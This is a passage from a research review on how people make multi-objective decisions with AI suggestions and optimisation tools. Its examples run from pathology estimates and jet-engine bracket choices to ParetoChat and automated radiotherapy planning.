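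Time pressure had a smaller effect on experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

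The experts also gave the AI more weight when they were hurried. Rosbach and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI, to 1, for adopting its estimate. An expert who first says 20 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30 per cent scores 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

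A lower average error did not guarantee better decisions. One kind of genetic test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading result. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7 per cent), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side. The AI led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29. The harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with it, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4. That comparison is tentative because there were only 19 such cases in each condition. Some of the changes might also have happened without the AI, because pathologists can give different estimates when they assess the same image twice. No group repeated the task unaided, so it is unclear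 how often this happened.

There may be no ideal moment to give a trauma team a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an early recommendation can influence the team before it commits to a treatment but has to rely on incomplete information. A later one is likely to be more accurate but less likely to change the team's decision. Zhang and Reicherts suggest offering support while people are still forming their ideas, but that period was short in the trauma study. In about half of all decisions, participants gave a first answer before hearing the examination findings.

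## Engineers choosing between conflicting objectives

A surgeon in the trauma study objected that many of the decisions depended on values, although the researchers marked every answer right or wrong. Engineering design choices can also depend on values. A lighter part usually bends more, and how much bending to accept for a given saving in weight depends partly on priorities. Experiments on such choices resemble the council's clinic decision more closely than the studies of pilots and doctors do, and some let people explore a range of options.

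### Choosing a jet-engine bracket

*Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) reports two experiments in which 90 people chose between metal brackets that support a jet engine during handling. All had studied mechanics at university, and 82 were still students. Each saw 30 pairs of brackets from a public design competition, with a 3D model of each bracket and a graph of its performance. In the first experiment, 33 people traded weight against strength, measured by how far the bracket moved under its worst load. In the second, 57 people also considered how long the bracket would take to print in metal.

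The screen marked one bracket in every pair as the AI's suggestion. The researchers simulated the AI using a ranking they had calculated beforehand. They suggested the higher-ranked bracket in 15 pairs and the lower-ranked one in 6. In the other 9, the two brackets ranked equally, so the suggestion was arbitrary. The simulated AI was therefore right in 71 per cent of the 21 pairs that had a better option. The table gives the median participant's results.

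| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairs with a better bracket** | | | |
| Followed the AI | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Chose it when the AI was right | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| **Equal pairs** | | | |
| Followed the AI | 78% | 45% | 44% |

The AI suggested the better bracket in 15 of the first 21 pairs, or 71 per cent. Participants followed it less often than this, mostly because they rejected good suggestions. With two objectives, the typical participant rejected about 4 of the 15 good suggestions and accepted 1 of the 6 bad ones. Participants still scored slightly higher than the 71 per cent they would have got by accepting every suggestion. However, nobody made the choices without suggestions, so the experiments can't show whether the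 suggestions helped.

The equal pairs reveal more about priorities. With two objectives, participants followed the arbitrary suggestion in about seven pairs out of nine. One of the most accurate participants described using it to settle close calls, because the model had exact figures and could calculate more precisely. Exact figures can resolve doubt about a fact, but in these pairs each bracket was better on one objective, and the AI had no information about which objective the participant cared about more. The suggestion had little influence when the two brackets were nearly identical, and much more when they differed widely in both weight and strength. Participants seem to have relied on it most when the trade-off was hardest to judge, although nine pairs are too few to be sure.

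With three objectives the effect disappeared, and participants followed arbitrary suggestions about as often as chance would predict. Many described a fixed order of importance, such as strength first, then printing time, then weight, which settles a tie without the AI's help. But the two experiments used different people and different brackets, and took place more than two years apart, so the third objective may not explain the difference. The three-objective result also changed when Nandy and colleagues counted near-ties as ties. Participants then followed suggestions more often than chance would predict under one definition of a near-tie, and less often under another. With two objectives, people still over-relied on the AI.

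About half of the people in the second experiment also saw another bracket with the same rank as the suggested one, as an explanation of the suggestion. The explanation had no detectable effect on their choices. Fifteen said these examples had helped them understand the suggestions, and 14 said they had not. This is not surprising, since a light, weak bracket can have the same rank as a heavy, strong one.

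### How the researchers decided which bracket was better

Nandy and colleagues ranked 381 brackets by *non-dominated sorting*, which divides designs into successive Pareto fronts. The method sets aside all the Pareto-optimal designs as front 1, then those that are Pareto-optimal among the rest as front 2, and so on until none remain. In this example with six invented brackets, lower is better in both columns.

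| Bracket | Weight | Movement under load | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200 g | 0.9 mm | 1 |
| Q | 300 g | 0.5 mm | 1 |
| R | 500 g | 0.2 mm | 1 |
| S | 350 g | 0.6 mm | 2 |
| T | 550 g | 0.3 mm | 2 |
| U | 600 g | 0.7 mm | 3 |

No bracket is both lighter and stiffer than P, Q or R, so these three make up front 1. Q is lighter and stiffer than S, and R is lighter and stiffer than T. Once front 1 is removed, no remaining bracket is both lighter and stiffer than S or T, so they make up front 2. Only U remains, and it makes up front 3.

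In the experiments, the bracket from the earlier front counted as the right answer, which makes P better than T. But P is 350 grams lighter than T and moves 0.6 millimetres more, so an engineer who would add more than about 58 grams to remove a tenth of a millimetre of movement should choose T. An engineer who can't allow more than 0.4 millimetres of movement has to choose T. U is also stiffer than P, although P is two fronts ahead of it.

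The ranking also depends on brackets that the participant can't choose. T is in front 2 only because R beats it. Without R in the competition, T would have been in front 1, tied with P, even though P and T themselves would be unchanged. R's existence is a good reason to keep looking before settling on T, but it doesn't affect which of P and T is better.

The real pairs with a "better" bracket were at least four fronts apart, which makes it more likely that one bracket was better on every objective but doesn't guarantee it. Some of the suggestions scored as correct were for a lighter but weaker bracket, and participants followed these less often when the weight difference was small. With three objectives, they often rejected a correct suggestion that was lighter and quicker to print but less stiff. Several explained that strength mattered most in an aircraft part. The ranking treated all objectives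 as equally important, so these engineers' choices counted as wrong even though many of their colleagues would share their priority.

Others considered things the ranking left out, such as how stress was distributed through the bracket. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) found that designers choosing among AI-generated designs picked the optimal ones most reliably when they saw only performance figures, and did worse when they also saw a picture of each design. Pictures may distract people, but they may also show something the figures omit, in which case the lower-scoring design could be the better choice.

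In the bracket experiments, every pair of brackets came with a suggestion, and participants could not explore the front for a third option. The experiments therefore measure how strongly a suggestion influences people who are weighing conflicting objectives. Testing whether exploring the front leads to better choices would require experiments in which people can explore it.

### Exploring alongside software

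In *Side-by-side Human-Computer Design using a Tangible User Interface* (2018), Law, Dhawan and colleagues gave 31 adults from varied educational backgrounds a real satellite design problem. Participants had to decide which of 12 climate sensors to put in each of five orbits. They moved blocks around a table, and a screen plotted the cost and scientific benefit of each arrangement.

In varying order, everyone explored designs alone, watched an AI search for designs, and explored while software continually tried small changes to their current arrangement, such as moving or swapping one sensor, and plotted the results. After each session, they had up to 30 seconds to build the best design they could.

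| Way of exploring | Distance of final design from the front | Sensor-orbit pairings tried, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.167 | 45 |
| Watching the AI | 0.155 | 40 |
| Side by side with the AI | 0.114 | 33 |

The distance measure avoids the main problem with the brackets. Any design on the front scores zero, so the measure didn't penalize anyone for preferring a cheap system to one with more scientific value.

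People did best after working side by side with the software, but the evidence is modest. Law and colleagues tested only for an improvement (p = 0.032 and 0.039 against the other two conditions). A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.06 and 0.08, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. In the middle condition, a person still built the final design after watching the AI, so the study did not test the AI alone. The front came from a much longer run of the same AI search, and the average participant's design fell short of it in all three conditions. An organisation that only wanted a design on the front could therefore have let the software run.

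Working with the software also narrowed the search. Participants tried about a quarter fewer pairings than they did alone, and one said that exploring alone "gave me more freedom to try something completely different". Software that suggests only small changes to someone's current idea can help them improve that idea but may also keep them from finding a different one.

People may also learn less when the software does more of the searching. In Chaudhari and Selva (2023), *Evaluating Designer Learning and Performance in Interactive Deep Generative Design*, 42 engineering students designed small lattices that had to be stiff and light. They spent eight minutes with each of three tools. With the first, they drew the bars themselves. With the second, they adjusted features such as the number of vertical bars, and the software redrew the lattice. With the third, they picked a starting lattice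 and how far to move from it, and the software looked for an improvement.

The automated search was better at making small improvements. About 20 per cent of its lattices beat their starting point on both objectives, compared with about 10 per cent of those the students drew. But the students were better at finding large improvements, and their lattices improved the front as a whole significantly more.

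After using the second and third tools, students answered questions about how each feature affected stiffness and weight. They did worse after the automated search on vertical bars (p = 0.03) and perhaps on horizontal ones (p = 0.08), with no significant difference for the other eight features. This is weak evidence that students learned less from the automated search. These results can't be compared with those for drawing by hand, because students took a different kind of test after that.

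The automated search also had a hidden bias. It tried many lattices but showed only the one that scored best when both objectives had equal weight. Chaudhari and Selva note that this favours the middle of the front. The tool therefore kept recommending a compromise, even to a student who wanted the lightest acceptable lattice.

### When the optimiser leads

*Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when software decides which designs people try. Forty novice designers tuned a virtual hand so that users could touch distant objects quickly without overshooting. The design had four settings, including how much the hand exaggerated a long reach and how strongly the controller vibrated.

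Half of the designers moved sliders and tested whatever designs they liked for up to an hour. The other half tested 40 designs proposed by an optimiser, then selected three from the Pareto-optimal ones it had found. It found 3.3 on average, so these designers often had very little choice. They spent about 76 minutes testing and 2 minutes choosing.

| | Designer leads | Optimiser leads |
|---|---|---|
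| Time to touch a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |
| Overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Designs formally tested | 12.5 | 40 |
| Effort (higher means more) | 24.9 | 13.7 |
| Room for self-expression (higher means more) | 44.9 | 23.0 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that the optimiser led to better designs, because overshoot was significantly lower and the difference in speed could be due to chance. The difference in speed was close to significant, though (p ≈ 0.07 by a rough calculation from the averages). Taken at face value, the averages show that designers with sliders made faster designs and those with the optimiser made more accurate ones, so neither group did better on both objectives. If the designers with sliders valued speed more, the two groups simply made different trade-offs. But three of them said they found handling two objectives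 at once hard, and one admitted working more on speed than on accuracy while fine-tuning. An optimiser that takes both objectives into account throughout would help with that.

Practice may also explain some of the difference. Each formal test involved touching 36 targets, so designers in the optimiser group touched 1,440 before the final measurements, compared with about 450 in the other group, plus informal tries. Each designer then tried out their own designs, and someone with more practice would probably overshoot less with any design.

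The effect on people's sense of control was much clearer. Designers in the optimiser group felt far less in charge of the process and felt less ownership of the result, although they were about as satisfied and confident as the others. One said the testing "felt like working for the AI". Two said that the AI had taken the lead and should take the responsibility. Yet these designers made the final choice themselves from a set of Pareto-optimal designs. Evidently, making the final choice is not enough for people to feel that a decision is their own if they had no say in how the software found the options.

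The optimiser widened the search, whereas the software on the satellite table narrowed it. Designers led by the optimiser covered about 1.5 times as much of the range of possible settings. This is probably because the optimiser tried unfamiliar combinations by design, while the satellite software stayed within one change of the person's current arrangement. Without an optimiser, people often stayed close to their first good idea. Six of the designers with sliders described something like this, and one was unhappy with a design but unwilling to spend the time to start again.

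Later work suggests that people can share control with an optimiser without losing its benefits. *Cooperative multi-objective Bayesian design optimization* (2024) reports that designers working with an optimiser got results comparable to those of an optimiser running without direct designer input, and did so more efficiently and with much higher engagement. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), designers could steer the search in ordinary language and felt more in control than with a system-led method.

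### Asking for trade-offs in a chat

ParetoChat, which Ceyhan (2026) developed at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, also relies on language. A user types a request such as "find a solution that balances both objectives equally". A language model translates it into weights, an order of priority or a target for each objective, and ordinary optimisation software then looks for a matching option. ParetoChat reports the result and how it interpreted the request. The user can save the option, reject it or ask for something different.

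In one demonstration, a user asked for a balance between the cost of a set of deliveries and the average delivery time, and got an option at €9,000 and 36 minutes. The user then asked for about 30 minutes and got an option at €25,000 and 34 minutes. Finding that too expensive, the user asked for something in between and got €14,000 and 35 minutes. From these three options, the user learned that saving the first minute costs €5,000 and the second another €11,000, without having to set a weight. The council got the same kind of information from its chart of clinic sites.

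Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with AI agents in place of people. A hidden formula represented each agent's preferences and scored every option the agent saw. The agent saw the scores but not the formula, and ParetoChat saw neither. Ceyhan compared the results with those of two established methods. In the reference-point method, the user names a target for each objective. In NIMBUS, the user says which objectives should improve and which may get worse. The table combines four types of problem. With linear preferences, an extra unit of an objective is always worth the same, while with nonlinear preferences it is worth less as the objective approaches its best possible value.

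| Method | Options examined per session, on average | Found the best option, linear preferences | Found the best option, nonlinear preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoChat | 5 to 7 | 41 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
| NIMBUS | 10 to 21 | 42 of 120 | 38 of 120 |
| Reference point | 9 to 25 | 47 of 120 | 56 of 120 |

ParetoChat's agents examined far fewer options than NIMBUS's. They found the best option almost as often when preferences were linear, but less often when preferences were nonlinear. When they missed it, they usually came close. The average loss was no more than 6.5 per cent of the gap between the best and worst Pareto-optimal options on any type of problem. When Ceyhan told the agents to continue for at least 15 rounds on some of the harder problems, they found the best option in 9 of 30 sessions instead of 1 on problems with three objectives, and in 7 instead of 5 on problems with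 four.

A trial on past courier schedules exposed a different weakness. The user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay, but ParetoChat only gave delay most of the weight, first 80 per cent and then 90. It put delay strictly first only after the user asked for the "lexicographic" method by name. The mistake did little harm here, because the total delay was already down to 285 minutes and fell no further. But few managers would know that term. They could notice the problem from the weights that ParetoChat displays, if they read and understood them.

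The company's courier software also accepts only weights and priorities, so it can miss good compromises no matter how the user words the request, just as the weighted sum could never select clinic site E.

Simulated users can show whether a series of requests leads towards a known goal, but real users often don't have one yet. Ceyhan cites Korhonen and Wallenius, who observed that people learn what they want as they go, return to options they had rejected, stop when they are tired, and may choose differently depending on where they start. The simulated users had fixed preferences and received an exact score for every option. Gemini 2.5 Pro both played the user and ran ParetoChat, so misunderstandings may have been rarer than they would be between a manager and a chatbot.

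The simulation also cannot show whether people would notice a misread request or feel that the final choice was theirs. Ceyhan reasonably treats fewer options as a sign of less mental effort, but a manager who has seen six options instead of twenty may also know less about how much improving one objective would worsen the others.

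## Cancer clinicians choosing a radiotherapy plan

Cancer clinicians often have to work out what they want from a plan for each patient, unlike ParetoChat's simulated users, whose preferences were precisely defined. Commercial planning software lets clinicians explore the trade-offs while they decide.

A radiotherapy plan sets the directions and strengths of the beams that a machine aims at a tumour. The beams also pass through healthy tissue. The prostate lies directly in front of the rectum, so a plan that gives the back of the prostate its full dose also irradiates the wall of the rectum. Because organs move, clinicians treat the tumour plus a margin of a few millimetres, together called the *target*. Giving part of the target less than the prescribed dose can spare the rectum but makes the cancer more likely to return, while giving the whole target the full dose makes lasting bowel problems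 more likely.

Hospitals set limits on the dose to the tumour and the dose to healthy organs. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that prescribes 60 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) over 20 sessions. It allows no more than 15 per cent of the rectum to receive 56.8 Gy or more. Many plans can meet all such limits, and choosing among them is largely a question of priorities.

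### Moving the sliders

Planners traditionally work by trial and error, changing the computer's instructions and waiting for a new plan each time. With trade-off exploration, also called *Pareto navigation*, the software computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans in advance and the clinician moves between them.

Hospital physicists in Austria describe planning a prostate case in Gesundheitsverbund's *The Power of Multi-Criteria Optimization*. They started with a plan they would have accepted for treatment. The software computed a set of alternatives around it in just under three minutes, then showed a slider for each organ and target they had selected. When they moved the slider to lower the rectum dose, the dose graphs changed immediately and the other sliders moved too. Lowering the rectum dose too far raised the bladder dose, because the target still had to get its radiation from some direction.

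The physicists' first attempt spared the rectum so much that the plan missed its goals for the target. They could prevent this by ticking boxes that protected those goals, which shortened the range of every slider. The finished plan gave the rectum 1.67 Gy less on average than their best plan made by hand, and was also slightly better for the bladder and target. The physicists say they could have made an equally good plan by hand, but without the sliders they might not have known it was possible.

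### How the software combines plans

The software can't compute a new plan for every slider position, so it blends the plans it already has. This works because the dose at any point in the body is a sum of beam strengths, each multiplied by a fixed factor. If a blend takes a share λ of plan 1 and the rest from plan 2, the dose at every point is:

dose = λ × dose from plan 1 + (1 − λ) × dose from plan 2

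Suppose the software has computed three plans for a patient. Each plan's shortfall is the amount by which the dose falls below the prescribed dose, averaged over all points in the target, with points at or above the prescribed dose counted as zero.

| Plan | Average rectum dose | Average target shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 22 Gy | 2.0 Gy |
| Middle | 25 Gy | 0.9 Gy |
| Coverage | 30 Gy | 0.4 Gy |

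A blend of 40 per cent of the middle plan and 60 per cent of the coverage plan gives the rectum 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 30 = 28 Gy. The blend's shortfall is at most 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6 Gy, and may be lower because one plan can make up for a cold spot in the other.

The coverage plan starts with a shortfall of 0.4 Gy. Between that plan and the middle plan, each gray taken off the rectum dose adds at most 0.1 Gy to the shortfall. If the clinician allows a shortfall of no more than 0.8 Gy, the rectum slider has to stop at 26 Gy.

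Without the middle plan, the software would have to blend the two extremes to reach 28 Gy, and the shortfall could be as high as 0.8 Gy instead of 0.6. More plans bring the blends closer to the true Pareto front, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of objectives. Wheeler and colleagues typically try three to five settings for each objective and compute every combination. Four objectives with five settings each require 625 plans, so they usually explore fewer than five objectives at once.

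Many clinical goals concern volumes, such as the share of the rectum that receives more than 50 Gy, and these don't blend the same way. Suppose one plan gives 60 Gy to the left half of the rectum and 30 Gy to the right, and another does the reverse. Each plan puts half the rectum above 50 Gy, but an equal blend gives 45 Gy everywhere, so none of it exceeds 50 Gy. The software therefore has to blend the doses and then recalculate the volumes.

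After the clinician has chosen a blend, the software still has to turn it into a plan that the machine can deliver. The Austrian physicists found that the final figures could differ from those on the slider screen by 0.5 per cent or more. They advise leaving a margin, since a plan that only just meets a goal on the screen may miss it in its final form.

### When clinicians see the whole front

Kyroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration of clinical preferences in treatment planning of radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, tested how the display affects what clinicians choose. For five patients, they computed Pareto fronts showing the trade-off between the dose to the rectum and the share of the target that received too little radiation. Nine radiation oncologists and ten medical physicists rated pairs of plans side by side. They then chose the best plan on the front, which they could now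 see.

| | Oncologists | Physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target under-dosed in the plans they rated best | 2.5–4% | 1–2.5% |
| Share under-dosed in the plans they chose with the front in view | 0.5–1% | 0.5–1% |

With the front in view, both groups moved to plans outside the range they had rated best, and the difference between the professions disappeared.

The front may have given clinicians useful information. Suppose the average rectum dose is 20 + 1/u Gy, where u is the percentage of the target that is under-dosed. Reducing u from 3 to 1 per cent adds only 0.67 Gy to the rectum. Clinicians who had accepted 3 per cent because they expected better coverage to raise the rectum dose much more would have good reason to change their minds. This trade-off is harder to see in pairs of plans than on a curve.

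The curve may also have influenced their choice. People tend to look for the bend in a curve, but where the bend appears depends partly on how much of the curve the chart shows. If a chart plots the same formula from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the point furthest from a straight line between the curve's two ends is at 1 per cent. If the chart starts at 0.5 per cent, that point moves to about 2.2 per cent, although the plans are unchanged. A curve also encourages clinicians to judge plans by the two quantities on its axes, when they might otherwise have looked more closely at where in the body the dose fell.

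The study can't separate these explanations because the task and the display changed together. Researchers could redraw the same front over different ranges and see whether clinicians' choices change. They could also ask clinicians to compare their new choice with their old favourite without showing the curve. Until then, the result mainly shows that even specialists' preferences depend on how the software elicits them. Ceyhan notes that interactive methods generally assume users can supply stable preferences, which may be appropriate for experts, but the preferences of the experts in this study were not very stable.

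A small pilot, *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, tested whether physicians still preferred the plans they had found with the sliders when they compared them blind with ordinary clinical plans. In the 12 brain tumour comparisons, physicians preferred the ordinary plan six times and the slider plan three times. In ten prostate comparisons, the physician who had done the planning preferred the ordinary plan six times and the slider plan twice, while a physician who had not been involved preferred the slider plan five times and the ordinary plan three times. Most of these preferences were slight, and with so few comparisons the differences could easily be due to chance. But the results give no sign that exploring the trade-offs led physicians to plans that better suited their own priorities.

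### Exploring once and automating afterwards

Clinicians face nearly the same trade-off with many prostate cancer patients. Wheeler and colleagues therefore used sliders to set a hospital's priorities once, and an automatic planner then applied those priorities to new patients.

The planner had fixed weights for the most important limits and for the target. To set the remaining weights, an operator explored alternatives for one patient and saved the weights behind the preferred plan. For each later patient, the planner pushed the organ doses as low as it could while keeping the same balance. The balance carried over well to other patients. When the researchers switched to a setting that spared the rectum more, its average dose fell by 7.4 Gy for the original patient and by 8.7 Gy for nine others.

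The researchers tested the method at two hospitals, using ten past patients from each to set the weights and 20 for the test. Staff at Velindre Cancer Centre in Cardiff, which developed the planner, ran the exploration, guided by each hospital's existing plans and by discussions with the hospital. Each hospital's clinicians therefore had a say in the balance but did not run the exploration. An oncologist and a dosimetrist (a specialist who designs plans) then compared the automated plans with the ones the hospital had used, without knowing which was which. The table gives the oncologists' verdicts.

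| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated plan better | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Equivalent | 0 | 6 |
| Automated plan worse | 2 | 1 |
| Change in average rectum dose | −3.7 Gy | −1.8 Gy |

The automated plans generally fitted the high dose less tightly around the target, which the hospitals had accepted during the exploration in return for a lower rectum dose. The study doesn't show how much the exploration contributed to the improvement, because nobody ran the same automated planner with weights chosen by trial and error. Some or all of the improvement may have come from the computer optimising more thoroughly than a busy human planner would.

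A later change at Hospital A is a better sign that exploration can inform judgement. After seeing the results, the hospital revised how its staff made plans by hand, and rectum doses stayed lower. Its earlier plans had a tighter fit but a higher rectum dose, which was not the trade-off its clinicians preferred when they compared the results.

Setting the balance once also gives every patient the same balance. A man who already has bowel disease might want more protection for the rectum than one whose main fear is that the cancer will return. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that the best balance may differ between patients and recommend comparing their method with exploration for each patient.

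Clinicians may not explore a Pareto front even when software has computed it. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* describes software that automates every step, from computing the Pareto-optimal plans to finishing the one used for treatment. Staff then make minor adjustments. The user gets something much closer to a single recommendation than to a set of plans to compare.

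### One finished plan from a machine

A machine learning system can learn priorities from past plans without anyone stating them. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues tested such a system at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto (*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients*, 2021). According to the hospital network's own account, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the system learned from the plans of 99 earlier patients. For each new patient, it found the most similar earlier patients and inferred a complete plan from theirs. If the earlier plans gave the rectum too much radiation, the new ones probably would too.

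Physicians compared the machine's plan with one made by a person, without knowing which was which. The first 50 patients had already been treated, so the choice did not affect their care. Another 50 received the plan the physicians chose.

| | Exercise | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine's plan chosen | 83% | 61% |

The machine cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 to 47 hours. Physicians found its plans acceptable about as often in both phases but chose them significantly less often when a patient's treatment depended on it. *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* (Ridley) quotes the paper as attributing the drop mainly to a change in physicians' "perception and preference" towards machine learning. But the physicians didn't know which plan was the machine's, so simple distrust of AI can't explain it.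 In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, says that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians went back to the one that looked more like their past treatments.

That may have been good judgement or habit, since nobody knows which plans would have led to better health. Most experiments on people deciding with AI use simulated decisions, and this study suggests people may choose differently when the consequences are real. The hospital now uses machine-made plans for most of its prostate patients. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from a company that sells planning software.

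At Heidelberg University Hospital, Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, tested software that outlined the organs and the target as well as making the plan. It took about 9 minutes, not counting the time to outline organs it didn't cover, compared with 87 for the usual process. For 22 patients, physicians compared its plan with the conventional one without knowing which was which. They chose the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated one for 4, judged the two equivalent for 6, and rejected both for 1.

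Yet the physicians rated 19 of the 22 automated plans acceptable. One of the other three was for the patient for whom they rejected both plans. So for nine of the 22 patients, they preferred the conventional plan even though they rated the automated one acceptable. Neugebauer and colleagues point out that physicians in routine practice often see only one plan and have to decide whether it is acceptable, not whether it matches their preferences exactly. If these physicians had seen only the automated plans, they would presumably have approved those nine.

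Some of those preferences were about where the tumour ends, which is mainly a question of fact, not values. The software drew smaller targets than the physicians, with a median of 54 cubic centimetres compared with 68, partly because it used only one type of scan. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, both kinds of plan used outlines drawn by people, and reviewers preferred the automated plan in 45 of 60 reviews. The Heidelberg result may therefore reflect the automatic outlining more than the automatic planning.

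Specialists can also disagree about the same plans. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, one oncologist preferred the automated plan in 10 of 16 cases and a second oncologist preferred it in 6, though both judged every automated plan acceptable. Showing oncologists a single finished plan would not reveal such differences, because both would have approved it.

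Once a hospital relies on automated plans, it usually stops making conventional ones to compare them with. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Medical Center Groningen kept a comparison by making a full manual plan for every fifth patient. The hospital used AI-based plans to treat 78 people with throat cancer over 28 months. A planner spent about two hours trying to improve each plan, then a team reviewed it slice by slice, and all 78 passed. In the 16 patients with both kinds of plan, the adjusted AI plans gave the main salivary glands 1.1 Gy less on average, but two of the AI plans missed a clinical goal and none of the manual plans did.

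With the two hours of adjustment, lymph node areas met their coverage goal in 88 per cent of patients, up from 78 per cent. The estimated risk of a moderately dry mouth fell only from 37.9 to 37.6 per cent. Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest that many patients may not need the adjustment, and that the hospital could eventually make a manual plan for every tenth patient instead of every fifth. That would save time but leave fewer chances to discover that the clinicians would have preferred a different plan.

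### The starting plan and the missing slider

People may not move sliders far from their starting positions. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods*, compared free search with the Zionts–Wallenius method on a problem with three objectives. In the Zionts–Wallenius method, people accept or reject proposed trade-offs, and the software uses their answers to narrow the possible weights. The starting point influenced people's final choices with this method but had no significant effect when they searched freely. This is mildly encouraging for sliders, which are closer to free search, though it doesn't prove that free search avoids the problem. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* found in an experiment with 320 people that the starting point could also distort the results of a more formal procedure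 for measuring what people value.

In radiotherapy, the starting plan can restrict the choice even if it does not anchor the clinician's judgement, because the software may build all the alternative plans around it. If the starting plan gives an organ 20 Gy and the alternatives extend 15 per cent either way, the clinician can explore doses from 17 to 23 Gy but will not see a plan at 15 Gy. A clinic could guard against this by occasionally starting again from a very different plan.

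Existing practice can also anchor clinicians' choices. Both hospitals in Wheeler and colleagues' study settled on a balance fairly close to the one they already used, although they could have chosen lower rectum doses with the sliders. Wheeler and colleagues describe this as reasonable caution, since the hospitals were already changing from manual to automatic planning. The researchers' own centre gives the rectum a higher priority.

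An organ can have a slider only if it has been outlined. In eight of the 22 Heidelberg patients, clinicians had to outline part of the bowel separately because it lay so close to the target and the software hadn't outlined it. The Groningen system originally left out the thyroid, the upper gullet and the area around the vocal cords, and the researchers added them before routine use. Like the pilots whose tablet left out traffic at Hanover, clinicians have to notice such gaps themselves, for example by looking at the full dose picture.

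### A few plans instead of the whole front

Time is especially short when clinicians plan treatment with the patient under anaesthesia, as in one treatment for cervical cancer that places a radioactive source inside the body. *ALMo* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for these cases. The clinician sets an ideal value and a strict limit for each objective and sees a small set of plans within those bounds. In a test on 25 past cases, planning took about 17 minutes, compared with the usual 30 to 60, and 65 per cent of the plans were better than the manual ones.

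Because the weight the clinician gives each objective is unknown, the system chooses a small set of plans intended to work reasonably well for any weights. For each possible weighting, it compares the best plan in the small set with the best plan available. It then picks the set whose worst result in these comparisons is highest. Suppose there are three plans, scored from 0 to 1, and room to show only two.

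| Plan | Sparing organs | Treating the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coverage | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the overall score is a weighted average, showing the two extremes guarantees at least 86 per cent of the best possible score. The worst case is a clinician who weights both objectives equally and gets 0.6 instead of 0.7. Any pair that includes the compromise guarantees only 70 per cent, because it omits one of the extremes. The rule therefore leaves out the compromise, which a clinician with equal priorities would choose. Showing a third plan would solve the problem here, but with more objectives, a short list will usually omit some clinicians' preferred plans.

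Cassimiro, Jones and colleagues, in *A Decision-Support Framework for Structuring and Reducing Large Multi-Objective Solution Sets*, group similar plans instead. Their method generates many proton therapy plans by varying the weights and checks how robust each plan is to changes in those weights. It then removes any plan that is clinically unacceptable or worse than another on every count, and shows one representative from each remaining group. They report that a few representatives preserve the relevant trade-offs. But whoever sets up the grouping has to decide which differences matter. Two plans for head and neck cancer might be grouped together because they differ only in the dose to the salivary glands, but that difference may be the main concern of a patient who dreads a permanently dry mouth.

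## Planners, designers and patients given several options

Grouping similar radiotherapy plans can hide a difference that matters to a patient. A planning model can also omit such a difference entirely, and then exploring its plans will not reveal it. Public planners have worked on this problem since the late 1970s with *modelling to generate alternatives*, or MGA. They assume that every model omits something that matters, so the model's best plan may not be the best in practice. They therefore use MGA to find several very different plans that score nearly as well in the model as its best one.

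### Finding plans that differ

Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, use a version of the method with these steps:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Decide how much extra cost is acceptable. This is the *slack*, here 10 per cent.
3. Put a penalty on whatever featured prominently in the plans found so far, then find the plan with the lowest total penalty that stays within the slack.
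4. Update the penalties and repeat.

In its simplest form, step 3 is:

minimise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, subject to cost ≤ (1 + s) × lowest cost

Each x is the amount of one ingredient in the plan, w is the penalty on that ingredient, and s is the slack.

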